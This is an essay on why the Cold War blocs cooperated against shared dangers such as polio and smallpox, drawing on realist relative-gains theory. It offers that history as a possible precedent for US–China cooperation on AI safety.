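# Cooperation on shared dangers between the Cold War blocs, and what it implies for AI risk

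## The Cold War blocs and why rivals cooperate at all

The Cold War was a confrontation between the United States, the Soviet Union and their respective allies from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The two superpowers never went to war with each other, but they constantly prepared for it, armed opposite sides in wars elsewhere, and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. During the same decades, their doctors, scientists, naval officers and diplomats worked together against dangers to both sides, including smallpox, polio, biological weapons, acid rain and nuclear accidents. Some of that work succeeded completely, but some achieved little, and the Soviet government secretly kept developing biological weapons after signing a ban on them.

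Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI see this history as a possible precedent for cooperation between the United States and China. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, start from the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check each other's nuclear activities. How well the precedent applies to AI depends on why the blocs cooperated while each was spending heavily to prevail over the other.

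### From Stalin's death to the Soviet collapse

A bloc is a group of states allied under one superpower. The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test. The Soviet Union brought its Eastern European allies into the Warsaw Pact in 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. Many countries, including India, belonged to neither bloc, and both superpowers sought their support. China began as a Soviet ally, but by the end of the 1960s Chinese and Soviet troops were exchanging fire on their shared border.

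After Joseph Stalin died in March 1953, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed him and announced a policy of "peaceful coexistence", under which the two systems would keep competing but without a war. Soviet delegates began to appear in places they had avoided. *敘事中的天花*, an essay by the historian Erez Manela on smallpox and the Cold War, describes one such return in May 1958, when a Soviet deputy health minister came to Minneapolis for the annual assembly of the World Health Organization, which the Soviet bloc had walked out of in the organization's first years. The thaw had limits. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and in October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. The following summer, the superpowers and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except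 those underground.

Détente was the easing of relations between the blocs from about 1969 to 1979. According to *1969–1976*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 determined to run the main lines of foreign policy from the White House, and he gave Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, the means to do it. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, handled much of the business privately. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls joking to Dobrynin in 1971 that he hoped to read the ambassador's reports about him once both had retired. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit long-range nuclear arms, along with accords on science, health, space and the environment.

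Détente weakened before it ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had never agreed on what it permitted, especially in the wars of Africa and Asia, and many Americans had expected it to end the Cold War. A second arms agreement, signed in June 1979, never came into force, although both governments kept to its limits for years. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter kept American athletes away from the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Ronald Reagan, who had called détente a one-way street, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983.

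The Cold War entered its last phase when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He accepted Reagan's "zero option", the removal of a whole class of missiles, as the basis of the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Snyder (1988) singled out this concession in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, written as events unfolded. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union itself.

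A joint project that began when relations were good therefore had to continue through periods when they were bad. Governments could respond with linkage, which makes cooperation on one issue depend on the rival's conduct on another, or with compartmentalization, which keeps cooperation on one issue going whatever happens on the others. Nixon and Kissinger practised linkage openly, and scholars still dispute whether they gained anything from it.

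### Why a mutual gain may not be enough

A shared danger is a harm that can strike both rivals and that neither can fully prevent alone. Realists, the international relations scholars who start from the absence of any authority above states, think cooperation against such a danger needs a good deal of explanation, even though both sides would gain from it. Mearsheimer (1994/95), in *False Promise of International Institutions*, names two obstacles: fear of cheating and concern about who gains more.

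The usual model of cheating is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) sets out, two players who cooperate lose 1 each, and two who defect lose 5 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and lose 5 when they could have lost 1. Over three rounds, each loses 15 instead of 3. Players who expect to meet again, and who can see what the other did last time, have a reason to cooperate. This is why verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, is important.

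The threat of later punishment is less effective at deterring cheating in military matters. Mearsheimer points out that weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, so a state that cheats may be able to win decisively before its victim responds. If one state can eliminate the other, there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

Suppose, though, that verification is perfect and nobody cheats. The second obstacle is still there. Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival, as opposed to what it gains in itself, and Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made them the centre of the realist case. With no higher authority to protect it, a state has to consider that today's partner may be tomorrow's attacker, and that the partner's larger share will then count against it. Grieco put this into a formula:

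$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

Here $V$ is a state's own gain from an agreement, $W$ is its rival's gain, and $k$ is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. $U$ is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. The state accepts if $U$ is positive and refuses if $U$ is negative.

Suppose an agreement brings one side 10 and the other 6, a gap of 4. At $k = 1$ the agreement is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to the side that gets 6, so that side accepts. At $k = 2$ it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so that side refuses, giving up a real gain of 6 to deny its rival a gain of 10. The side that gets 10 wants the agreement more as $k$ rises, because a gap in its favour adds to its utility (14 at $k = 1$, 18 at $k = 2$), but it can't sign alone.

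Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share that a state will tolerate. The side that gains less accepts only if

$$\frac{V}{W} > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

At $k = 1$ a state must get at least half of what its rival gets, at $k = 2$ two-thirds, and at $k = 9$ nine-tenths. The 6-to-10 split lies between the first two thresholds, so the state getting 6 would accept it at $k = 1$ but not at $k = 2$. Shifting just half a unit, to make the split 6.5 to 9.5, would raise that state's utility at $k = 2$ from −2 to 0.5, enough for it to accept. Realists can therefore explain a fair amount of cooperation between enemies. Mearsheimer's example is Cold War arms control, where the parties could shape the terms to match the distribution of power.

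Most of the argument is about the size of $k$. Grieco held that it stays above zero even between allies, though it is lower for them than for adversaries. It is higher when the gains have military value. Much technology is dual use, meaning it serves both peaceful and military purposes. For example, the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Grieco expected less cooperation where civilian gains also add to military strength, while his liberal opponents expected more, because the total benefit is larger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies almost the same idea to AI. It models two competing economies, each of which values its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. An economy that pauses for safety therefore falls behind if the other does not.

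### What the formula leaves out

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but thought Grieco too pessimistic, partly because Grieco's formula doesn't match his prose. Grieco wrote that a state refuses to cooperate whenever its partner gains more. But his formula takes the state's own gain and subtracts the gap between the two gains, weighted by $k$. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and $k$ is 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. That is still positive, so the state cooperates even though it gains less than half as much as its partner.

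Lieshout's other, deeper objection is that Grieco did not ask what happens to a state if there is no agreement. A state that faces certain destruction by a third party will ally with a partner that gains far more from the alliance, however much it resents this, because the alternative is worse. Gains have to be measured against that alternative, which makes them large when the shared danger is serious. If the gap is still 4, as in the earlier example, but the agreement spares one side a loss of 60 and the other a loss of 64, the side with less to gain accepts at any $k$ below 15, so the same gap now hardly matters.

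In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They cite work by Duncan Snidal showing that relative gains are unlikely to matter much when the possible absolute gains are large, or when more than two states take part. They add that the importance of relative gains also depends on whether military technology favours attack or defence, and they note Mearsheimer's concession that relative gains may matter less when each side has nuclear forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate. Both superpowers had such forces by the end of the 1960s. On that reasoning, a shared vaccine or a common method of measuring sulphur should not have alarmed either side, since it could not have helped one to disarm the other. The arms race continued anyway, so the governments plainly did not treat $k$ as zero.

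Keohane and Martin argue that when states fear uneven gains from cooperation, international institutions can help by supplying reliable figures on how much each state gains. Institutions can also help states settle on one of several possible bargains when each prefers a different one.

Neither camp won the argument outright. Grieco, Powell and Snidal still disagreed in a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, in which Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case instead of answering it. The most useful correction is probably Robert Powell's, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* reports it. He argues that a state's concern with relative gains is an effect of its security environment, so the concern itself needs explaining, and treating it as a fixed trait begs the question. Nobody can observe $k$ either, so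 anyone can explain a failed negotiation afterwards by declaring that $k$ must have been high. The formula is useful for keeping the quantities separate but weak at predicting what a government will do.

The same essay makes a more radical claim, taken from the bargaining theorist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative. On this view, anything important enough to fight over can be divided, so a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other. That fits a border or a market but fits a shared danger poorly, because one country's freedom from an epidemic takes nothing from its neighbour's. The parties can still quarrel over who pays, who gets the credit and what know-how changes hands.

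A model of two cautious states tends to miss other motives for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues list several: a risk may be too large for any single government to manage, the costs may be too great for one treasury, predictable contact may lower the chance of accidental escalation, or the technological leader may decide that it is safer if its rival is safer too. Manela adds that the superpowers' competition for influence in the Third World itself led them to work together there. A government can gain by being seen to help, so some of the value of an agreement may come from the rivalry.

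### Five questions for each case

Historians can use archives to answer five plainer questions about what $V$, $W$ and $k$ represent, though archives don't record the values themselves.

1. Who was in danger? A harm that threatens both populations gives both governments something to lose by refusing. If it falls mainly on one of them, or on third countries, the other needs a different reason to take part.

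2. How much military value was at stake? This is the nearest observable thing to $k$. It covers the danger itself and any equipment or skill that the rival might pick up while helping to fight it.

3. What secrets did each side have to disclose? Verification can cost as much as cheating if the inspectors learn things they were never meant to see. Negotiators can sometimes design around this. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, the country below may inspect the aircraft beforehand, hold it to agreed sensors of limited resolution, or supply an aircraft of its own.

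4. Who carried out the work? Virologists and admirals answer to different people and have different things to hide. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics and companies often cooperate across a hostile border for reasons that have nothing to do with their governments' quarrel, such as a colleague's rare expertise.

5. What happened when relations worsened? Willingness to sign something in 1972 is weak evidence, because signing was then in fashion. The winter of 1979–80 was a harder test, since governments had to decide, programme by programme, whether to punish the other side by stopping work that also protected their own people.

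## Soviet trials of the American oral polio vaccine

Polio threatened both blocs in the 1950s. Most infections are harmless, but about one in 200 causes permanent paralysis, most often in children. American doctors counted 57,628 cases in 1952. The Soviet Union had the lowest rate in Europe in 1929, but epidemics began there after the Second World War. It had 17,000 to 22,000 cases a year between 1955 and 1958, according to *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova 2023), which draws on Soviet health ministry files and the papers of the American virologist Albert Sabin.

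### Two vaccines

Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formalin. After an injection of the dead virus, the body makes antibodies that keep live virus from reaching the nerves. The gut gets little protection, so a vaccinated child can still catch the virus and pass it on.

Sabin, at the University of Cincinnati, weakened live poliovirus by passing it repeatedly through monkey cells. The weakened virus is swallowed, multiplies in the intestine and builds immunity there. Vaccinated children also excrete it, which can immunise the people around them. But as the virus spreads from child to child, it may regain its ability to paralyse, which virologists call reversion. A strain developed by Sabin's rival Hilary Koprowski reverted in a 1956 trial in Belfast.

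Salk's vaccine was ready before Sabin's. More than 1.3 million children took part in its field trial, and the US government licensed it on 12 April 1955, the day the results came out. Within weeks, batches from Cutter Laboratories that still contained live virus had paralysed about 200 people. Franklin's *A Cold War vaccine* recounts that the accident left the foundation that had paid for Salk's trial reluctant to take on another. Millions of American children also soon had antibodies from Salk's vaccine, so a trial of Sabin's among them could not have shown which vaccine was protecting them. Sabin had tested his vaccine on thirty prisoners in Ohio. He next needed a very large number of children who had received neither vaccine, in a country where polio was spreading.

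### The 1956 visits and the shipment of the strains

Early in 1956 a Soviet medical delegation toured American polio laboratories, mainly to learn how to make Salk's vaccine. The delegation included Mikhail Chumakov, the head of a new polio institute in Moscow, his wife and colleague Marina Voroshilova, and Anatoly Smorodintsev, a virologist from Leningrad. The Americans made them travel by train and suspected that at least one of the supposed doctors worked for the KGB. The group stopped in Cincinnati, where Chumakov and Sabin liked each other immediately, although they barely shared a language.

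Sabin went to the Soviet Union that June, after two FBI interrogations, and stayed a month. He agreed with Viktor Zhdanov, a deputy health minister, to send virus strains to Smorodintsev for testing. Smirnova found that Sabin also had to write reports for the US government on his conversations with the visitors and the laboratories he saw in the Soviet Union. The government evidently regarded the exchange as a source of intelligence as well as a medical project.

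The strains needed clearance. According to *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018), the State Department and the FBI approved the cooperation even though the Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help in making biological weapons. This relative-gains argument was probably weak here, because the Soviet Union already had plenty of dangerous poliovirus in its own epidemics and a weakened form added little. Skill in growing viruses in bulk was a more serious concern, but the Soviet delegation had come to study exactly that, with official permission.

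Sabin sent the first lots to Smorodintsev in October 1956. Chumakov was then busy producing Salk's vaccine. By 1958 he had lost faith in it, and he asked Sabin for all the live vaccine he could spare. Sabin sent enough for 300,000 children.

Getting permission inside the Soviet Union was at least as hard. Smorodintsev began in 1957 with 67 children, and by July 1958 about 1,200 had received the vaccine in Leningrad orphanages, which officials chose because they were closed communities. When a ministry committee discussed larger trials that August, one neurologist pointed out that the Americans were hesitating to run them at home. Zhdanov answered that the cheaper live vaccine threatened American drug companies' profits. Soviet supporters of the live vaccine put the cost of three doses at 10 kopecks, compared with 4 roubles for Salk's vaccine. Chumakov and Smorodintsev accepted personal responsibility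 for anything that went wrong. In December the health minister of the Russian republic still objected. Chumakov's son later said that his father settled the matter by telephoning Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, on a Kremlin line.

### The 1959 trials and the mass campaign

The large trials started in the Baltic republics early in 1959, under a plan that allowed for 100,000 people. In the first four months, more than 500,000 people received the vaccine in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan, and by May the national total had passed two million. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (Chumakov et al., 1961) gives a total of 15.2 million for 1959. On 16 December the health minister ordered the vaccination of everyone between two months and 20 years old. By the end of 1960, about 77.5 million people, or 36.7% of the population, had received the vaccine,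 according to *Long-Term Use of Oral Poliovirus Vaccine from Sabin Strains* (Grachev, 1984).

Nearly all of them took the vaccine as a sweet. Most children had three doses a month apart, one for each type of poliovirus, and a later schedule added a fourth dose containing all three. The N.Z. Press Association's *Oral Polio Vaccine* reported that Chumakov demonstrated the method in Copenhagen in July 1960 by eating the sweets in front of 700 polio experts. He also wanted whole districts vaccinated within days. According to *Immunisation under conditions of scarcity*, a history of vaccination in East Germany, this was because vaccinating nearly everyone susceptible at once leaves the weakened virus few people to pass through and little chance to revert to a dangerous form.

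The organisers gave nobody a placebo. Chumakov said their only aim was to wipe out polio, so the evidence that the vaccine worked came from case numbers before and after vaccination. Lashkevich (2013), in *History of Development of the Live Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, a review from Chumakov's old institute, reports that the Baltic republics went from about 1,000 cases a year to fewer than 20 in the third quarter of 1959. The second figure covers only three months, but they include the summer, when polio normally spreads. Elsewhere cases fell to between a third and a fifth of their earlier level. Chumakov and colleagues also compared regions that used the live vaccine in 1960 with regions that had used Salk's between 1958 and 1960. The regions using the live vaccine did not have the usual summer and autumn rise in cases, while Salk's vaccine had not changed the basic course of the epidemics. Smorodintsev's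 team vaccinated 1.7 million children in four republics in 1959 and called the vaccine "quite innocuous" in Smorodintsev, Drobyshevskaya and colleagues (1960), *Immunological and epidemiological effectiveness of live poliomyelitis vaccine in the USSR*.

The vaccine was not entirely harmless. Smorodintsev had tested for reversion by passing the virus through the intestines of ten children in succession, and found that its virulence rose and fell at random. Lashkevich writes that the 1959 campaign caused no polio within a month of vaccination, but that result depended on how doctors explained the cases they saw. In July 1958 George Dick, a virologist in Belfast, told Sabin that Smorodintsev had mentioned in conversation a paralysed child in the Leningrad trials. The child had entered the orphanage five days before vaccination, and Smorodintsev thought the infection came from outside. He may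 have been right, but he told the ministry that the vaccine was safe. Smirnova suspects that an official admission would have ended the trials.

Virologists accepted only in the early 1960s that the live vaccine itself occasionally paralyses people. Smirnova gives the modern rate as 1.5 to 3.5 cases per million. At that rate, the 1959 campaign would have paralysed a few dozen people, far fewer than the vaccine protected. Their cases would have been very hard to pick out in a country with thousands of ordinary polio cases.

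### Why Western experts doubted the results

In Salk's trial, children were randomly assigned to receive the vaccine or a placebo, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which a child had received. Any large difference between the two groups therefore had to come from the vaccine. The Soviet trials had no such comparison, and polio cases rise and fall even without vaccination. American cases roughly halved between 1952 and 1955, mostly before Salk's vaccine came into general use, so a fall by half after a vaccination campaign would have proved little. A fall of two-thirds or more in several regions at once, with polio nearly vanishing from the Baltic, is much harder to explain by chance.

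That reasoning holds only if the figures were reported honestly, and many Americans suspected that they were propaganda. John Paul, a Yale virologist and friend of Sabin's, proposed that the WHO send his colleague Dorothy Horstmann to check the figures. The WHO served as a neutral host, an organisation that both blocs accept as the setting for joint work, although the Soviet Union had only recently returned to it. From late August to mid-October 1959, Horstmann visited Moscow, Leningrad, Tashkent and Riga, as well as Poland and Czechoslovakia, where a smaller trial had vaccinated 140,000 children.

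Horstmann reported that the laboratory work was of a high standard, that she had no reason to doubt the surveillance of polio cases, and that the vaccine was safe. She was more cautious about how well it worked, because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and little time had passed. She wrote only that the fall in cases "suggests that the vaccine may have played a significant role". She thought such a programme needed a medical service "organized almost on a military basis". Vargha points out the irony that Western experts distrusted Soviet figures because the state controlled everything, while Horstmann treated that control as a reason to believe them.

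Horstmann's visit dealt with one of the two doubts. She could establish that competent people were counting cases properly, but the trials still had no control group. In *The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the USSR, 1959* (1991), Horstmann credited the favourable assessment with reviving interest in the oral vaccine in the United States and opening the way to large trials there.

### The American licence

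On 24 August 1960 the US Surgeon General declared live vaccine suitable for use in the United States. His statement, Burney (1960), *Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, includes the reasoning of the committee that chose Sabin's strains over those of his rivals. The committee considered how much each strain damaged the nerves of monkeys, whether the virus entered the human bloodstream, and experience in the field. The monkey tests were the most important laboratory evidence. Stanley Plotkin, who worked on a competing strain, recalls in *Life in vaccine science* that Sabin's strains did best in those tests and also had the advantage of the Soviet trials. The Soviet data therefore helped Sabin's vaccine a great deal, but they were not the only reason it was approved.

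The committee worried that the vaccine virus could revert to a dangerous form as it passed from person to person. The Soviet experience could not settle this, because Soviet doctors had vaccinated nearly everyone at once, while American families would go to their own doctors at different times, giving the virus more chances to spread and revert.

Licences followed between 1961 and 1963, first for the separate virus types and then for all three combined, so histories give different years. In March 1961, with licensing still pending, the Chicago Tribune (1961) reported 77 million Soviet recipients and at least 300,000 American ones. Vargha attributes the delay to the wide use of Salk's vaccine, memories of the Cutter accident, and American hostility to anything resembling socialised medicine. A Hungarian virologist remembered Sabin blaming manufacturers with unsold stocks of Salk's vaccine,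 but Sabin was not a neutral source, having feuded with Salk for years.

### What made it work

The friendship between Chumakov and Sabin was important, and the trials might never have happened with a different pair of scientists. Chumakov had lost a post in 1952 for refusing to dismiss Jewish colleagues, and Sabin came from a Jewish family in Białystok, which was part of the Russian Empire when he was born. Their trust also helped when Smorodintsev claimed that putting the vaccine into sweets would weaken it. Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and to the US National Institutes of Health, and both found the vaccine at full strength. Chumakov had also invited Salk to the Soviet Union, but Salk declined and later regretted it.

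Their trust was not widely shared. Vargha cites the memoir of Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician who went to Moscow to assess Sabin's vaccine and met Soviet virologists who firmly opposed it. They argued that Salk's vaccine must be safe because the Americans had used it on their own children. Some thought Sabin's might be a plot to destroy a Soviet generation. Boda's delegation recommended Sabin's vaccine anyway and kept quiet about the dispute.

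Both sides gained something they could not easily have got alone. The historian Saul Benison argued in *International medical cooperation* (1982), which Vargha draws on, that rising polio convinced the Soviet authorities that ignoring American research would do them too much harm. Sabin got his test population, and American regulators got evidence from millions of children without exposing American children. The Soviet Union bore most of the early risk and got most of the early benefit, and neither government seems to have minded the imbalance.

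The work required the Soviet side to disclose few secrets. It had to show foreigners its laboratories and polio figures, but neither revealed anything about its armed forces. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, calls the joint vaccine work "mostly clandestine", which seems too strong for polio, since Hungarian newspapers followed the 1956 visit as it happened. But what counts as secret depends on the government as well as the subject. Less than ten years earlier, under Stalin, a Soviet–American contact over cancer research had ended in a show trial and a patriotic campaign, which Vargha contrasts with the polio work in *The Socialist World in Global Polio Eradication*.

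Rivalry helped too. Vargha argues that competition between the superpowers brought more money into science on both sides, and that Eastern European governments embraced the vaccine partly to show that socialism looked after children better. Chumakov and Smorodintsev competed as well, dividing the Soviet republics between their institutes. The worst quarrel with Sabin was over credit, the one benefit that the two sides could not both have in full. On 17 June 1959 the newspaper *Izvestia* blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and gave the impression that Smorodintsev had invented the vaccine. Sabin sent telegrams demanding a correction, Chumakov publicly disowned the article within days, and the Soviet delegation apologised at a WHO meeting. Eight years later a Soviet brochure left Sabin out again. Americans were touchy about credit too. In 1961 a senior US health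 official assured Congress that all the original questions had "started and worked on in this country".

The cooperation also survived May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the incident wrecked a summit in Paris. That month, 73 foreign scientists attended a polio conference in Moscow, and in June a Soviet delegation presented its results in Washington and received a standing ovation. By then, though, neither government could have gained much by breaking off the cooperation. Soviet laboratories were making the vaccine themselves from strains they already had, so an American boycott would mainly have deprived the Americans of the data.

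## The eradication of smallpox

By the 1950s neither superpower had smallpox at home, so it was a less direct threat to them than polio. The variola virus passed from person to person, covered its victims in pustules and killed about a third of those who caught the common severe form. Survivors were scarred and immune for life. Vaccination had eliminated smallpox from the Soviet Union by 1936 and from the rest of Europe and North America by mid-century. But about 60% of the world's people still lived where smallpox was endemic, meaning it circulated all the time.

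### Zhdanov's proposal

In May 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who had arranged with Sabin for the polio strains, presented a report on smallpox in Minneapolis to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states. He proposed that they eradicate the disease worldwide. His report set a timetable of ten years, but the accompanying draft resolution set one of only four or five. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

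According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, the idea was Zhdanov's own. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox but had to keep vaccinating because travellers kept bringing it into Soviet Central Asia from Afghanistan and Iran. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) reports hundreds of imported cases a year. The official history is probably more accurate here, and it counts 537 between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year.

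The Soviet Union's other motive was prestige. The United States paid for most of the WHO's biggest project, a campaign to eradicate malaria, and the Soviet Union had no part in it. A smallpox campaign would give the returning Soviet delegation a project of its own.

The assembly asked for a study in 1958 and voted unanimously for eradication in 1959, but provided hardly any money. The director-general, Marcolino Candau, had estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in endemic areas, at 10 cents each, would cost $97.7 million. The WHO's planned smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640. For several years the programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four or five in the field.

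American delegates stayed silent in both debates. Manela found a briefing paper, written for Khrushchev's 1959 visit to the United States, that recommended steering Soviet enthusiasm towards the malaria campaign. But malaria was much harder to eradicate. Mosquitoes carry the parasite, and they were becoming resistant to DDT, the insecticide the campaign relied on. Smallpox spread without an insect and had no animal host. By the early 1960s American public health specialists were telling one another that smallpox was the better disease to try to eradicate.

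### The American turn

On 18 May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975", but he did not promise a specific sum. Manela gives political reasons for the timing: the malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in the Third World, and the White House wanted something to announce for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. A smallpox campaign was cheap and uncontroversial. Americans were also spending $15 million to $20 million a year on vaccination to keep the disease out. The Science History Institute describes the alarm when an infected boy flew from Brazil to New York and took a train to Toronto.

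The administration presented the programme abroad as a way of rising above the Cold War, but at home one official justified American health aid by saying that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

The WHO still had to find the money. For 1967 Candau requested $2.4 million for smallpox, which would raise the organisation's whole budget by 16%. He was a malaria specialist who feared a second public failure, and he offered to cut the smallpox money when rich countries complained about the increase. France and the United States tried to cap the budget. According to the Science History Institute, the State Department had told its delegates to support money for smallpox without openly supporting eradication, because it did not want to appear to be cooperating with Moscow. The delegates may have wanted to fit the smallpox money into a smaller total budget. A year after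 Johnson had offered to help them, developing countries outvoted the American delegates and passed Candau's full request by the narrowest margin of any budget vote in WHO history.

The Intensified Programme began on 1 January 1967. It was led by Donald Henderson, an epidemiologist from the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta, which kept paying his salary. Senior WHO officials had insisted on Henderson because they thought that if the Americans wanted eradication, they should lead it. The official history estimates that smallpox was then infecting 10 million to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 million to 2 million of them.

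### From mass vaccination to containment

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every endemic country within four or five years. Some places had already run repeated vaccination drives and still had smallpox. The Intensified Programme kept mass vaccination but added a way to find and stop each outbreak.

Eradication first required a reliable vaccine. The vaccine contained live vaccinia, a related virus that gives immunity to smallpox, and in liquid form it spoiled without refrigeration. Freeze-dried vaccine could withstand tropical heat until a vaccinator mixed it with liquid for use. But when the WHO surveyed the world's supply in 1967, much of it failed international standards. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, reports that some laboratories checked potency only by vaccinating a group of children. Two reference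 laboratories began testing vaccine for the whole programme. The standard test required keeping samples at 37 °C for four weeks, but in 1969 researchers showed that an hour at 100 °C was an adequate substitute.

In 1968 the programme introduced the bifurcated needle, whose two prongs hold a small drop of vaccine between them. The vaccinator dipped it and pricked the skin several times. A thousand needles cost $5, and staff could sterilise and reuse them. A villager could learn the technique in 10 to 15 minutes, and a vial vaccinated four or five times as many people as it had with the older method of scratching vaccine into the skin.

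Surveillance was harder to introduce than the needle. Henderson had run the CDC's surveillance section, and he wanted every clinic to report its smallpox cases each week so that field staff could investigate them. Many local staff were used to mass campaigns and saw little point in this. The programme also began to measure progress by the number of cases reported instead of the number of people vaccinated.

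Once a team confirmed a case, it isolated the patient and vaccinated the people living within a certain distance. This worked because practically everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash, and people without symptoms did not pass it on. Teams in western and central Africa also found that it spread more slowly than most experts had thought, which gave them time to contain outbreaks. Of the 21 countries in that regional programme, 17 were free of smallpox within two years. Zhdanov's report had mentioned a similar method, but his draft resolution left it out. The English city of Leicester had developed that method in the nineteenth century because so many residents refused vaccination.

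Brazil had its last case in 1971, and Indonesia and Afghanistan in 1972. India, Nepal and Bangladesh took until 1975, with tens of thousands of health workers searching for cases. In India, staff sometimes paid infected beggar families small sums to stay in isolation. They also used force at times. Manela cites a night raid in Bihar in which vaccinators broke into a tribal leader's house and held him down.

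### Doses, dollars and staff

The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine directly to individual countries between 1958 and 1979, and another 298 million through the WHO between 1967 and 1984. Histories put its contribution at either 1.4 billion or 1.7 billion doses, depending on whether they include those given through the WHO. The United States gave 190 million directly and 2.4 million through the WHO. Donors supplied a little over 2 billion doses, about four-fifths of them from the Soviet Union. The Soviet share of all the vaccine used was smaller, because laboratories in the endemic regions were also making some 250 million doses a year by 1971.

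International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to about $98 million, which happens to be very close to Candau's 1959 estimate for vaccinating everybody. These were the largest sources in the official accounts:

| Source | $ million, 1967–79 | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 | Staff, supplies and local costs |
| United States | 25.0 | Aid to western and central Africa, cash |
| Sweden | 15.7 | Cash, mostly for India and Bangladesh |
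| Soviet Union | 8.8 | Vaccine |
| Netherlands | 2.8 | Cash |
| Canada | 2.5 | Cash and vaccine |

The Soviet figure is low mainly because of how donors priced vaccine. Most valued it at $10 to $16 per thousand doses, although it cost $30 to $40 to produce in industrialised countries. At those costs, 1.7 billion doses would have been worth $51 million to $68 million, at least twice the American total. The comparison is rough, since the doses cover a longer period and Soviet costs may have differed.

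The book prices also suggest when the vaccine arrived. The Soviet entry includes $5.3 million of direct gifts, which would be 330 million to 530 million doses at $10 to $16 per thousand. If that is right, the Soviet Union had delivered well over half of its 1.4 billion doses before the Intensified Programme began.

*Smallpox Eradication*, a joint study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Brookings Institution, puts American spending at $32 million, compared with $25 million in the official history. The higher figure may include part of the American contribution to the WHO's regular budget, or aid given before 1967. Either way, the United States could recover the money in about two years by ending routine vaccination.

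CSIS puts the worldwide return on smallpox eradication at 400 to 1, but that ratio depends on whose costs it counts. The WHO's 1966 plan expected a total cost of $180 million, with the endemic countries paying about 70% of it. On that split, if the ratio counts only international money, the return for the programme as a whole would be about 120 to 1, which is still very large.

The programme was nevertheless short of money for most of the time it ran. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson wrote that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May. Swedish money had already been crucial in India, where the campaign proved far harder than its planners expected. The United States supplied more than 100 technical staff, and people of 73 nationalities took part, but most of the 150,000 or more field workers came from the countries where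 smallpox was endemic.

### Objections and bad batches

The Soviet government was unhappy about Henderson's appointment, arguing that a Russian should run the programme because the Soviet Union had proposed eradication. In May 1967 Henderson nervously approached Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to ask for continued vaccine donations. By Henderson's account, Venediktov told him "we have checked you out" and promised full support. He could not officially guarantee vaccine for more than a year at a time, but explained that Soviet factories usually kept meeting a production quota once planners had set it.

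Some Soviet vaccine was ineffective. Complaining publicly might have humiliated the programme's main supplier, but saying nothing would have left people unprotected. Henderson's staff could rely on a rule from 1958, when the WHO's executive board accepted the first Soviet gift and required donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. After 1967 the staff applied this rule to all vaccine in WHO-supported programmes, including direct gifts between governments. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the official history's closing assessment, vaccine from some other industrialised countries failed too, so testing did not single out the Soviet Union.

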